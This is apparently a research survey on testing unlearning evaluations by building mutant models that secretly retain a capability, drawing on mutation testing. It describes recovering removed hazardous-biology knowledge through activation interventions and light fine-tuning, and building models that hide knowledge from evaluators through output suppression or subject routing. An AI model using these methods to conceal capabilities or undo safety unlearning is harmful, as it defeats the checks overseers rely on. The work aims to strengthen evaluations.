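# Validating unlearning evaluations with models that keep a known capability

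## What removal evaluations test, and how mutation testing works

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and traces interest in unlearning to data protection rules such as the right to be forgotten, copyright disputes over training text, and worry that models hold knowledge useful to people who mean harm.

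Deleting the offending text and retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive to do even once, and requests keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for erasure 31 days apart under European law, which sets a 30-day deadline for each request. Retraining separately for each request is impractical, so researchers look for cheaper procedures that get roughly the same result.

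The field's vocabulary still comes from the retraining ideal. Call the full training data $D$. The forget set $F$ is the part whose influence should go, and the retain set $R$ is the remainder, whose influence should stay. A model trained from scratch on $R$ alone is the retrained reference: it shows what the model would have been like had it never seen $F$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning as closeness to that reference. Training involves chance, so they compare distributions over models and not single models. Unlearning succeeds, to within a tolerance $\tau$, if

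$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ some chosen measure of distance. In exact unlearning the two distributions are identical.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this and call most other uses something like suppression or editing. Their objection is reasonable, but the looser usage is now common, and it includes the dangerous-knowledge cases. Nobody can list every document that taught a model its virology, so nobody can specify $F$ or retrain a reference model without it for comparison.

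The methods also differ in what they change. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve of them by mechanism. Some push the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from those of the original model. Others scramble the internal activations that forget-set text produces, for instance by steering them toward a random vector. A few train the model to answer "I don't know". None of these training objectives directly measures whether the weights still hold the knowledge.

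### Ways of looking for what is left

A removal evaluation is a procedure for judging whether a targeted capability is still in the model. Most evaluators ask the model questions. They score multiple-choice answers by accuracy and often score free answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text appears, in order, in the model's output. Both scores are easy to compute but can mislead. Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it leaves out what a model writes when it answers freely. Yoon and colleagues point out that lower text overlap is not always better. A model retrained without the targeted data would still get some words right by sensible guessing, whereas a model that refuses every question can score near zero while behaving nothing like the retrained one.

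Membership inference is a method from privacy research for estimating whether a text was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. Lee and colleagues score how well this method separates forget-set text from similar text the model never saw, then compare that score with the retrained reference's. Abnormally high loss also counts as a failure, because it reveals that the text once had some special status. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the attack behind this score can vary a lot between random samples.

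Adversarial prompting changes the question without changing the model. An evaluator rewords the question, translates it, mixes it with other questions, or wraps it in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

Evaluations can also bypass the output and use a probe, typically a small classifier, to try to recover the targeted information from the model's internal activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues for checks at this level because a model can stop producing sensitive text while its hidden states still carry the information. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes the related argument that similar forgetting scores can come from a localized change to the network or from almost no change.

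Relearning means training the unlearned model a little further and measuring how fast the capability returns. Any model can learn a subject that is new to it, so the speed is informative only when compared with that of a model that never had the capability. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found that a few training steps brought supposedly forgotten information back. Fan and colleagues found that methods which alter output probabilities generally held up better when the new training text came from the forget set, and that methods which scramble activations held up better when it came from unrelated tasks. An evaluator who tried only one kind of text could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

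Finally, an evaluation can quantize the model, which means storing its weights as coarser numbers. Developers routinely do this to save memory, and it can undo unlearning, presumably because rounding wipes out small shifts in the weights. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses quantization as a check because it introduces no additional target data, so any knowledge that becomes recoverable afterwards did not come from the check.

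### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks turn up constantly in this literature, and they differ most in how well anyone can know the right answer.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, with 20 pairs per author written by GPT-4. Because the authors are fictional, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A retrained reference takes little compute because it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors.

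Their main measure of forgetting starts from a truth ratio. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the right answer and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of five wrong answers in the same format. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

with exponents that correct for the length of each answer. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth, even if it no longer reproduces the wording from its training data. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retrained reference. A high p-value counts as success.

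MUSE tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether a model can recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference still works. It also measures how much general usefulness the model keeps, and what happens as forget sets grow and unlearning requests accumulate. Most of the eight unlearning methods tested reduced recitation and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

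WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 questions, but the public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions cover precursors to hazardous information and closely related material, to avoid publishing the hazardous information itself. An unlearning method succeeds if accuracy falls on these questions but holds up on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) objects that few MMLU questions are close to the removed material, so a method could ruin a model's knowledge of harmless microbiology without anyone noticing. A bigger problem for validating unlearning evaluations is that WMDP has no retrained reference, so a low score can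 only be compared with the score from random guessing.

### What a pass leaves open

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, show that a model can pass an unlearning test in one script and fail it in another. They applied their own unlearning method to Llama 3 in English, using a multilingual version of TOFU. The model passed in English, with a p-value of 0.257, above the required 0.1. It also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written with Latin letters, but failed on the same facts in Hindi's own script. Bilingual reviewers had accepted 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the failure.

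A failed test shows only that the model differs from the retrained reference, and that difference could come from leftover knowledge or from damage to the model's Hindi. The study also covers only one unlearning method and uses invented facts. Still, an evaluator who tested only in English would have passed this model.

A statistical test can give a p-value above the threshold because there is no difference or because the test is too weak to detect one. Statisticians call a test's ability to detect a real difference its power, and a null result from a test of unknown power is weak evidence that there is no difference. Removal evaluations have the same problem. When a model scores low on a quiz, a jailbreak fails, or a probe finds no trace of the capability in the activations, the capability may be gone, or the evaluation may have missed it.

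Evaluations can also raise false alarms. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) notes that some metrics give high scores for knowledge that a model does not have. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the procedure detects a capability that is present and how often it reports one that is absent. The evaluator can measure both rates directly by running the procedure on models already known to have or lack the capability.

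### Planting faults to test the tests

Programmers have the same difficulty with test suites. A program may pass all its tests because it is correct or because the tests are poor. Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. *A Mutation Carol 2* (Lipton, 2022) traces it to a paper Lipton wrote as a student in 1971, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) presented it to working programmers.

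The procedure is short: plant small faults, run the tests, count what they catch. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, give the standard version. The tester begins with a program that passes its tests. A mutation operator, which is a rule such as "replace *and* with *or*", produces copies that each contain one small change. These copies are the mutants. The tester runs every mutant through the test suite. If any test gives a different result from the original program, the suite has killed the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. Some survivors behave exactly like the original on every possible input. They are equivalent mutants, there is nothing in them to detect, and no general algorithm can pick them all out. The mutation score leaves them aside:

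$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{non-equivalent mutants}}$$

Take a function that decides whether someone may rent a car:

```
def may_rent(age, has_licence):
    old_enough = age >= 21
    return old_enough and has_licence
```

Mutant A changes `and` to `or` in the last line. Mutant B changes `>=` to `>` in the line above. Suppose the test suite has a single test, which checks that the function returns False for a 30-year-old without a licence. The original function returns False, so the test passes. Mutant A returns True, because being old enough is now sufficient, and the test kills it. Mutant B returns False like the original and survives. The mutation score is 1 out of 2.

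The surviving mutant also shows the programmer which test is missing. Nothing in the suite checks the boundary at 21, so the programmer adds a test that expects True for a 21-year-old with a licence. Mutant B returns False, so the new test kills it and the score rises to 2 out of 2. The original function passed every test before and after this change, so its results alone didn't reveal the gap.

Gopinath and Görz (2024), in *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints*, call mutation analysis the gold standard for judging test suites. They also call it one of the most computationally intensive methods, since in the worst case it requires running the full suite on every mutant.

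Real bugs are often more complex than a swapped operator, but the founders of mutation testing gave two reasons why catching swapped operators still matters. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct, so the faults worth testing for are small differences between the written program and a correct one. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors also catch more complex ones.

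*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) explains how the assumption of a competent programmer fits together with the coupling effect. Suppose a program passes its tests, and the tests also distinguish it from every close program that behaves differently. If the programmer was competent, the correct program is either this one or one close to it. The tests have ruled out the close programs that behave differently, so this one is correct. There are usually far too many close programs to check, so the tester tries a small set of them, called mutants. The coupling effect is the claim that tests which distinguish the program from the mutants in this set will also distinguish it from all the other close programs that behave differently. This is an empirical claim, and *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of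 mutation testing at Google, treats it as a foundational assumption that needs checking against real faults.

### From programs to models

The parts carry over to removal evaluations as follows.

| Software | Language models |
|---|---|
| Correct program | Clean control: a comparable model that never learned the capability |
| Mutant | A model deliberately built to keep the capability |
| Mutation operator | A repeatable recipe for building one kind of mutant |
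| Test suite | The removal evaluation |
| Killed mutant | A mutant on which the evaluation correctly reports that the capability remains |
| Equivalent mutant | A supposed mutant no different from a clean control in the capability at issue |
| Mutation score | The share of non-equivalent mutants that the evaluation detects |

The analogy with software is reversed in one respect, because the fault here is an ability. A software mutant is a damaged copy of a working program, but here the mutant is the model that has the capability, and the model that lacks it serves as the "correct program."

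In mutation testing, a programmer starts with the original program and can easily make mutants from it. In unlearning, an ordinary trained model already has the capability, and the clean control is harder to get because it has to be trained without the relevant data. For TOFU, that takes a short fine-tuning run. For WMDP, it would mean filtering biology, chemistry and computer security out of a pretraining corpus and training a new model from scratch. The untouched original model is also not a very useful mutant, since it answers every question openly and even a poor evaluation would detect the capability. A useful mutant has to be about as hard to detect as a model on which unlearning has failed without obvious signs.

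Suppose now that an evaluation catches nearly all of a varied set of mutants and passes the clean controls. It then passes a newly unlearned model. One would like to conclude that the capability has probably gone. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The mutants really hold the capability. If one of them does not, a pass is the right verdict on it, and anyone who counts that pass as a miss underrates the evaluation. The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the evaluation under test, or the argument is circular.
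2. The clean controls really lack the capability. A control that picked up some of the knowledge from stray training text will make a correct alarm look like a false one.
3. The measurement of detection is fair. An evaluation that raises the alarm on every model will catch every mutant. A threshold that somebody tuned on the same mutants will also look better than it is.
4. Planted capabilities resemble the ones that real unlearning leaves behind. Software testers have the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect to lean on at this point. It is not clear what the counterpart of a competent programmer would be for unlearning methods, which may fail in ways that nobody thought to plant. A model that somebody trained to hide its chemistry behind a password could be much easier to catch, or much harder, than one in which an unlearning method left some chemistry behind by accident.

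## What counts as a residual capability

Researchers must define what it means to keep a capability before they can build a model that keeps one or say that an evaluation missed one. A model may answer a question it first refused after someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further, but even a control model that never learned the material will get some questions right.

So the definition needs a comparison. A residual capability is the targeted capability that a model still shows after removal, beyond what a model that never learned it would show under the same elicitation. Elicitation is any effort to bring out what a model can do, by prompting, by changing its internal activations or by further training. Let $S(M)$ be a model's score on questions about the target, $e$ an elicitation procedure, and $e(M)$ the model under that procedure. Let $C$ be a clean control, drawn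 from the models that training without the material could have produced. The excess is

$$\rho_e(M) = S(e(M)) - \mathbb{E}_C\big[S(e(C))\big]$$

and $M$ has a residual capability at budget $b$ if some procedure within $b$ makes $\rho_e(M)$ larger than ordinary variation among clean controls can explain. The budget has to state how many queries the evaluator may make, whether the evaluator can read or change the weights, and how much further training is allowed, on what data.

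To measure residual capability, an unlearned model's score after further training has to be compared with that of a clean control given the same training. Suppose the unlearned model scores 60% after training on ten examples. If the control reaches 27%, the excess is 33 points, but if the control reaches 58%, the excess is only 2 points.

"A model that never learned it" is ambiguous. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are usually both called unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of particular records, as in a privacy request for erasure, so the control is the retrained reference. The paper reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole subject, such as bioweapons, for safety. The forget set $F$ is then only a sample of the subject, so the control must have seen no examples of it. If $\mathcal{A}$ is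 the training procedure and $F_{\text{full}}$ is every example of the subject in the training data $D$, the privacy control is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$ and the safety control is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F_{\text{full}})$.

The two controls can lead to opposite conclusions. If one photograph of a cat is removed from the training data, the retrained model will probably still recognise the cat, because it learned from other cats. That ability doesn't count as residual if the goal was privacy, but it does if the goal was to stop the model recognising cats. The controls coincide only when the forget set contains every example of the subject.

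### Suppressed only in the output

The simplest residual capability is an answer that the model still computes but no longer outputs. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) produced this deliberately in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They took a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and fine-tuned only its last layer on nine of the classes. Accuracy on the tenth fell from 94% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine fell only from 94.0% to 93.2%. The earlier layers were unchanged, so they had lost no information, yet a test of accuracy alone would rate this as excellent unlearning.

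Something similar happens in language models. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied Zephyr-7B, a chat model, after treatment with RMU, one of the methods that scramble activations. RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9% (guessing gives 25%). An intervention on the activations that changed no weights restored it to 64.7%. The intervention could hardly have supplied the answers to 1,273 questions, so the weights must still have held them.

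Suppressed knowledge counts as a residual capability for privacy, since the records still influence the model and only the expression of that influence has changed. For safety, it depends on what attackers can do to the model. Łucki and colleagues treat unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers significant accuracy without teaching the model the material, which seems right for openly released weights. If the public can only send prompts, suppression that withstood every prompt would be enough unless the weights were stolen. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) sets a higher ideal, in which the unwanted behaviour stays absent under extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning.

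### Surviving in other phrasings

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for competence that plausibly comes from the forget set but extends beyond its exact examples. It includes facts that return under paraphrase. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether common unlearning metrics detect this kind of capability.

The test needs text that draws on the forget set without resembling it. The algorithm first fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set. It then repeatedly rephrases sentences from the forget set, favouring words that the fine-tuning made more probable. At the same time, it pushes the sentences away from the forget set in the model's embedding space, the numerical space in which the model represents text. Finally, it keeps only sentences that are fluent, far enough from the forget set, and more probable under the fine-tuned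 copy than under the original. About a hundred such sentences make a test set.

Jia and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments, and WMDP's biology texts. They scored each result with seven metrics, giving 126 comparisons between the forget set and its related text. In 61.1% of them, the two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. Differences this large were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by the biology texts (22 of 42) and the comments (17 of 42).

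The metrics did not miss surviving knowledge 61% of the time, because in 9 of the 77 disagreements the related text looked better forgotten than the forget set. The algorithm also searches for sentences likely to cause disagreement, and the gap generally grew as the required distance grew. More seriously, the comparison has no clean control, because the filter selects fluent sentences, which a model that never saw the novel might also find easy to predict. The experiment still shows that a score on the forget set's own wording is a poor substitute for a score on related wording, so an evaluation that uses only the original wording is suspect.

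For safety, knowledge that the model still reveals when a question is reworded clearly counts, because an attacker can use different phrasing from the benchmark's. For privacy, it also matters whether the model could have learned the same thing from other data. A diagnosis that appeared only in one patient's record counts if the model gives it in reply to a reworded question. Skill at predicting fan fiction about a deleted novel might not count, since a model trained on the fan fiction but not the novel could have the same skill.

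With images, researchers can define "slightly different" exactly. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, do so for image classifiers. Let $(x, y)$ be a forget-set image and its label, $m$ the unlearned model, $a$ a model retrained without the forget set, and $x'$ a random variation of $x$ within distance $\tau$. The residual knowledge around $x$ is

$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

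A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises altered copies of the image more often than the retrained model does. As before, this compares the unlearned model with a clean control, but here the elicitation method is to make tiny changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of forget-set images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03, which is too small for a person to see. Before interpreting this as memory, we would want to know how often one retrained model beats another in the same way by chance.

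Hsu and colleagues also prove that an unlearned and a retrained model can be statistically close and still disagree near a given image, and they call such disagreement inevitable in high dimensions. The theorem is weaker than "inevitable" suggests. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ bound the gap between the two models' distributions, the probability of disagreement that it guarantees is at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\epsilon})$, which approaches zero as $\delta$ does. Disagreement alone is also weak evidence of memory, because the retrained model may be the one that gets the altered image right. Their own unlearning method, RURK, penalises a model for recognising altered forget-set images. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small changes and below 1 for larger ones. They leave the extension to text for future work.

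### Readable in the activations but not in the answers

A probe's accuracy is easy to misread. Gao and colleagues tested SalUn, which trains the weights most relevant to the forget set toward random labels. After unlearning, the networks' output accuracy on the forgotten classes was between 0 and 3.4%. They then trained a linear probe on each network's last-layer features, using pictures from all classes, including the forgotten ones. They did the same for a network that had never trained on the forgotten classes.

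| Classes removed | Probe accuracy after SalUn | Probe accuracy, never trained on them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 92.57% | 77.35% | +15.22 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 77.80% | 85.20% | −7.40 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 72.66% | 60.94% | +11.72 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 56.52% | 30.36% | +26.16 |

A network never trained on aeroplanes still has features for edges, wings and sky, and the probe learns the label during its training. Most of the 92.57% is therefore not residual capability, though about 15 points of it may be. For the single class from CIFAR-100, the excess is negative.

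Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy that ties each class's output weights to the average features of that class, so that unlearning cannot act on the output alone. Combined with UNSIR, another unlearning method, it lowered probe accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class from 85.29% to 31.16%. The never-trained network, which is the clean control, scored 77.35%, so probe accuracy moved from above the control to far below it. The remedy also partly restored the class at the output, where accuracy rose from 0.48% to 12.91%.

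Other researchers compare the geometry of the activations directly. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without one class to see how much clean controls differ from one another. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score on which 1 means identical geometry. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks averaged about 0.80. The study did not include SalUn, but all seven unlearning methods it tested scored below the controls' range. SSD, for example, scored 0.603 and Amnesiac 0.087, although both had zero accuracy on the forgotten class. In a larger test, *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the roughly 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. Measured by CKA, every unlearned model stayed closer to the original than to the retrained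 model.

But an unusual geometry does not necessarily encode any knowledge. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested CKA on 60 language models, half of which had trained on the forget set. Given one model of each kind, CKA ranked them correctly only about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Their own measure asks whether a working model can make use of what the activations hold. Activation patching means copying activations from one model into another in the middle of a computation. The recipient is the original model, which still has the knowledge. Lee and colleagues feed it a question together with the right answer. At a single layer $l$, where the model is about to predict the words of the answer, they overwrite its activations with those of another model and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Activations from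 a retrained model lack the fact and cause a fall of $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$. Those from the unlearned model cause a fall of $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. If the fact is gone, the two falls should match. The Unlearning Depth Score for the question is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\ 0,\ 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

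summed over layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ exceeds 0.05. Zero means the knowledge is untouched, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model.

On the same 60 models, UDS ranked 97.1% of pairs correctly. A model that had seen only half of the forget set scored 0.496, close to the expected 0.5. One model trained to answer "I don't know" averaged 0.076, so it kept almost all of the knowledge, though it scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions. Newer training objectives remove more of the knowledge. The best version of NPO, which lowers the probability of forget-set answers, scored 0.619. Its simplified successor, SimNPO, reached 0.739, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers, reached 0.816. Of these three, only AltPO passed 0.77, the cut-off that best separated the models of known status.

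All of this evidence comes from TOFU's fictional authors, mostly in a model with one billion parameters, and a network may store facts from a short fine-tuning run differently from facts it learned throughout pretraining. The clipping also hides overshoot. When Lee and colleagues dropped the retrained model from the calculation, the ranking of 150 unlearned models barely changed, but individual scores no longer had a fixed meaning. That hardly matters for choosing between methods, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a particular model has lost a capability.

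When the goal of unlearning is privacy, a trace of the information in the activations counts as a residual capability if outsiders can get the weights, since a probe that recovers a patient's diagnosis discloses it just as an answer would. When the goal is safety, a readable trace is a warning, but it should count only when somebody can get the model to use it, because a classifier can recover the right label from a network without the model being able to help with a weapon.

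### Returning after slight training

In the best-known result of this kind, Łucki and colleagues (2024) trained the RMU model a little further. Five samples from the forget set raised its score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Ten samples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised it to 61.6% and lowered the model's general ability by less than two points. After training on the same ten samples, a model unlearned with NPO scored 52.7%, and one that had only learned to refuse scored 57.0%. Reading answers off the RMU model's intermediate layers had given at most 31.8%, so an evaluator who relied on that check would have missed the capability.

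A sceptic can still object that recovery alone proves nothing, because an evaluation that trains on the answers can create the capability it reports. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning is unavoidable, but point out that recovery took little training on little relevant data. Ten texts about general biology cannot contain most of the answers to a long exam on hazardous biology. This argument is persuasive, but it relies on a guess about how a clean control would behave, because their experiment had none. A control with a good grounding in ordinary biology might start well above 25%, and ten examples might make it better at multiple-choice questions. This seems unlikely to explain thirty points, but how much it does explain is unknown.

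Yong and colleagues included controls in their study. They gave each network five images from the forgotten class and counted how many epochs, or passes through the training data, it needed to recognise at least 90% of test images from that class.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
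| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | none |

The clean controls also recovered, so recovery alone does not show that a capability remained. SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than the controls and kept more of their other abilities, which is good evidence of a residue, though from only two or three runs each. SCRUB probably started giving the same answer to everything, since it scored 90% on one class and zero on all the others (last column), so its result is weaker evidence of a residue than it first appears. Amnesiac never recovered, although its geometry was the furthest from the controls among the methods reported above, so a large internal difference does not necessarily make relearning easier.

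The result also depends on the criterion for recovery. Hsu and colleagues removed half of a class and counted epochs until the loss on the removed images came within 5% of the original model's. Their retrained network, the clean control, needed about 17 epochs, and NegGrad+, another unlearning method, needed one. SCRUB had not reached that threshold after 30 epochs, although it recovered fastest by the other definition. A claim about relearning therefore means little unless it states how much training was allowed and what counted as recovery.

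For safety, a capability that fine-tuning quickly recovers counts as residual if an adversary can fine-tune the model, which is always possible with open weights. For privacy, it depends on what the further training contains. If training on unrelated text brings back someone's address, the address was still in the model. If the training has to include the address, the trainer already knew it and learns nothing new about where the person lives. Unusually fast relearning would then reveal only that the record was once in the training data. That leak is smaller but can still be serious if the data came from, say, an addiction clinic.

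### Inferred from what the model was allowed to keep

Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, imagine a regulator who orders the developers of a lung-disease model to remove hospital identifiers because the model had learned to associate one hospital with severe cases. After the developers remove them, patients' postcodes and each hospital's scanner settings still reveal the hospital. In an experiment on partly synthetic heart-disease data, Mazhar and Galhotra removed smoking as an input, and two standard tests of feature importance showed that its influence was negligible. Their own test showed that smoking still affected the predictions substantially, through blood pressure and body mass index.

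Mazhar and Galhotra call this residual influence. It is not a residual capability under the definition used here, because they removed smoking by retraining the model without it. The retrained model is itself the clean control, so it cannot exceed the control. The regulator may still have good reason to object to the bias, but unlearning the hospital's name more thoroughly would not help. Somebody would also have to remove the postcodes or restrict how the model uses them.

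If a model can deduce a private fact from public ones, that also does not count as a failure to erase the private record, even if the deduction is unwelcome. In safety evaluations, a model with no residual capability can still be dangerous. For example, a model that never read about a toxin might work out how to make it from ordinary chemistry. If the unlearned model and the clean control both score 60% on the dangerous questions, the removal has worked but the model is still dangerous. A safety evaluator therefore has to report both scores as well as the gap between them.

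## Designing mutants: models that keep a known capability

A software tester can make a mutant by changing one line of code, but a neural network has no such line because its weights are learned from data. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks. The tester can plant a fault in the training data or the training program and then retrain the network, or can edit the weights of a trained network.

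### Faults planted before or after training

DeepMutation has eight operators that act before training and eight that act after it. The first eight duplicate, mislabel, delete, reorder or add noise to part of the data, or change the network's layers. The other eight add noise to weights, shuffle them, silence or swap neurons, or disable a layer. On small image classifiers, Ma and colleagues usually altered 1% of the data or the weights. They discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of the images the original classified correctly, because almost any test set would reveal a fault that large.

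Unlike Ma and colleagues, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) set out to imitate human mistakes in *DeepCrime*. Their tool plants faults before training, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) traces the tool's 24 operators to 793 faults in real deep-learning systems, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) explain in *DEEPMETIS* how the tool sets the strength of a fault. For missing data, it starts by deleting 99% of the training set. If the tests catch that mutant, it tries 49.5%, and it keeps narrowing the range until it finds roughly the mildest deletion that the tests still catch. Because training involves chance, DeepCrime trains the original model and every mutant 20 times each.

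This retraining is slow. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites a DeepCrime analysis of one small digit-recognition network that took more than 123 hours. Editing a trained network is much faster. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports a comparison from *TEASMA* (2023) in which mutation after training was about 150 times faster than mutation before training.

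The second, a 61-fold difference, comes from *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025). MuFF took 339 seconds per mutant on average and DeepCrime took 20,545, though the ratio ranged from 6 for a digit classifier to 132 for a network that predicts where an eye is looking. MuFF is about 15 times slower than DeepMutation++, an extension of DeepMutation, because it checks that its mutants are stable. Quick edits can be erratic. When Kim and colleagues applied the same DeepMutation++ operator twice to the same digit classifier, the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. MuFF's operators only shrink selected weights, replacing $w$ with $(1-\lambda)w$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the tester can adjust the damage smoothly.

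Most of these operators are unsuitable for removal evaluations without changes, because after random damage nobody knows what the network can still do. Removal evaluations can still use the choice between retraining and editing, the adjustable strength, and the practice of building each mutant several times.

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) argues that the analogy with software is often muddled. Training data acts as a test suite while a network is learning, so an operator that corrupts the data changes the tests, not the program. The paper asks researchers to state which part they treat as the program and which as the test suite. This objection does not carry over to removal evaluations, where the training data is only a means of building the model. The paper also objects that nobody knows what counts as a small change to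 a network, and that problem remains. A builder therefore has to judge a mutant by its measured behaviour rather than by how many weights changed.

### Seven operators for removal evaluations

The simplest operator is partial removal. The builder trains a model on only some of the target facts, so the builder knows from the training records which facts the model could have learned, and can confirm with ordinary questions that it learned them. Evaluations that use few questions or report only an average should have trouble detecting what such a model kept. If a model keeps three of 48 facts and an evaluator asks about ten of the 48 at random, the evaluator will miss all three 49% of the time.

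A builder can also teach every fact in a single format or language, such as only in biographies or only in Hindi. *OpenUnlearning* used a similar method to make 30 models, teaching them TOFU's facts as the original questions and answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. The models also covered five learning rates and two stages of training. The training records and a test in the taught format establish which facts each model has learned.

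These mutants should challenge evaluations that always ask in the same way. Real unlearning leaves similar gaps. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), models treated with the ELM method recovered some accuracy when the prompts changed, especially in Hindi. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that results also depended on whether the model wrote freely or the evaluator compared the probabilities of fixed answers. The builder has to check that the knowledge appears only in the intended format, because a model taught in Hindi that answers equally well in English is no different from an ordinary model that has the knowledge.

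Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, suppress knowledge at the output by lowering the scores that a model which has learned the facts gives to the right answers, just before it outputs a word. The weights do not change, so they must still contain the knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, uses a real unlearning method, NPO, but lets it alter only the upper layers. The computations below those layers therefore remain bit-for-bit identical to the original model's.

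That guarantee depends on where the facts are stored. If the knowing model retrieved them only in its upper layers, freezing the lower layers would not preserve them. Kaleem could read the answers from the middle layers, so retrieval was not confined to the upper ones. Mutants of this kind should be hard to detect from answers alone, but an evaluator who can inspect activations or train the model further has a much better chance of finding the kept knowledge.

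Routing by subject combines two models with a switch. In Yang and Yeung's version, any question that names a target goes to a model that never learned about it, and all other questions go to one that did. The builder can confirm that the capability remains by removing the switch. An evaluator who can only ask questions should find the capability very hard to detect, because the answers about the target come from a model that lacks the facts.

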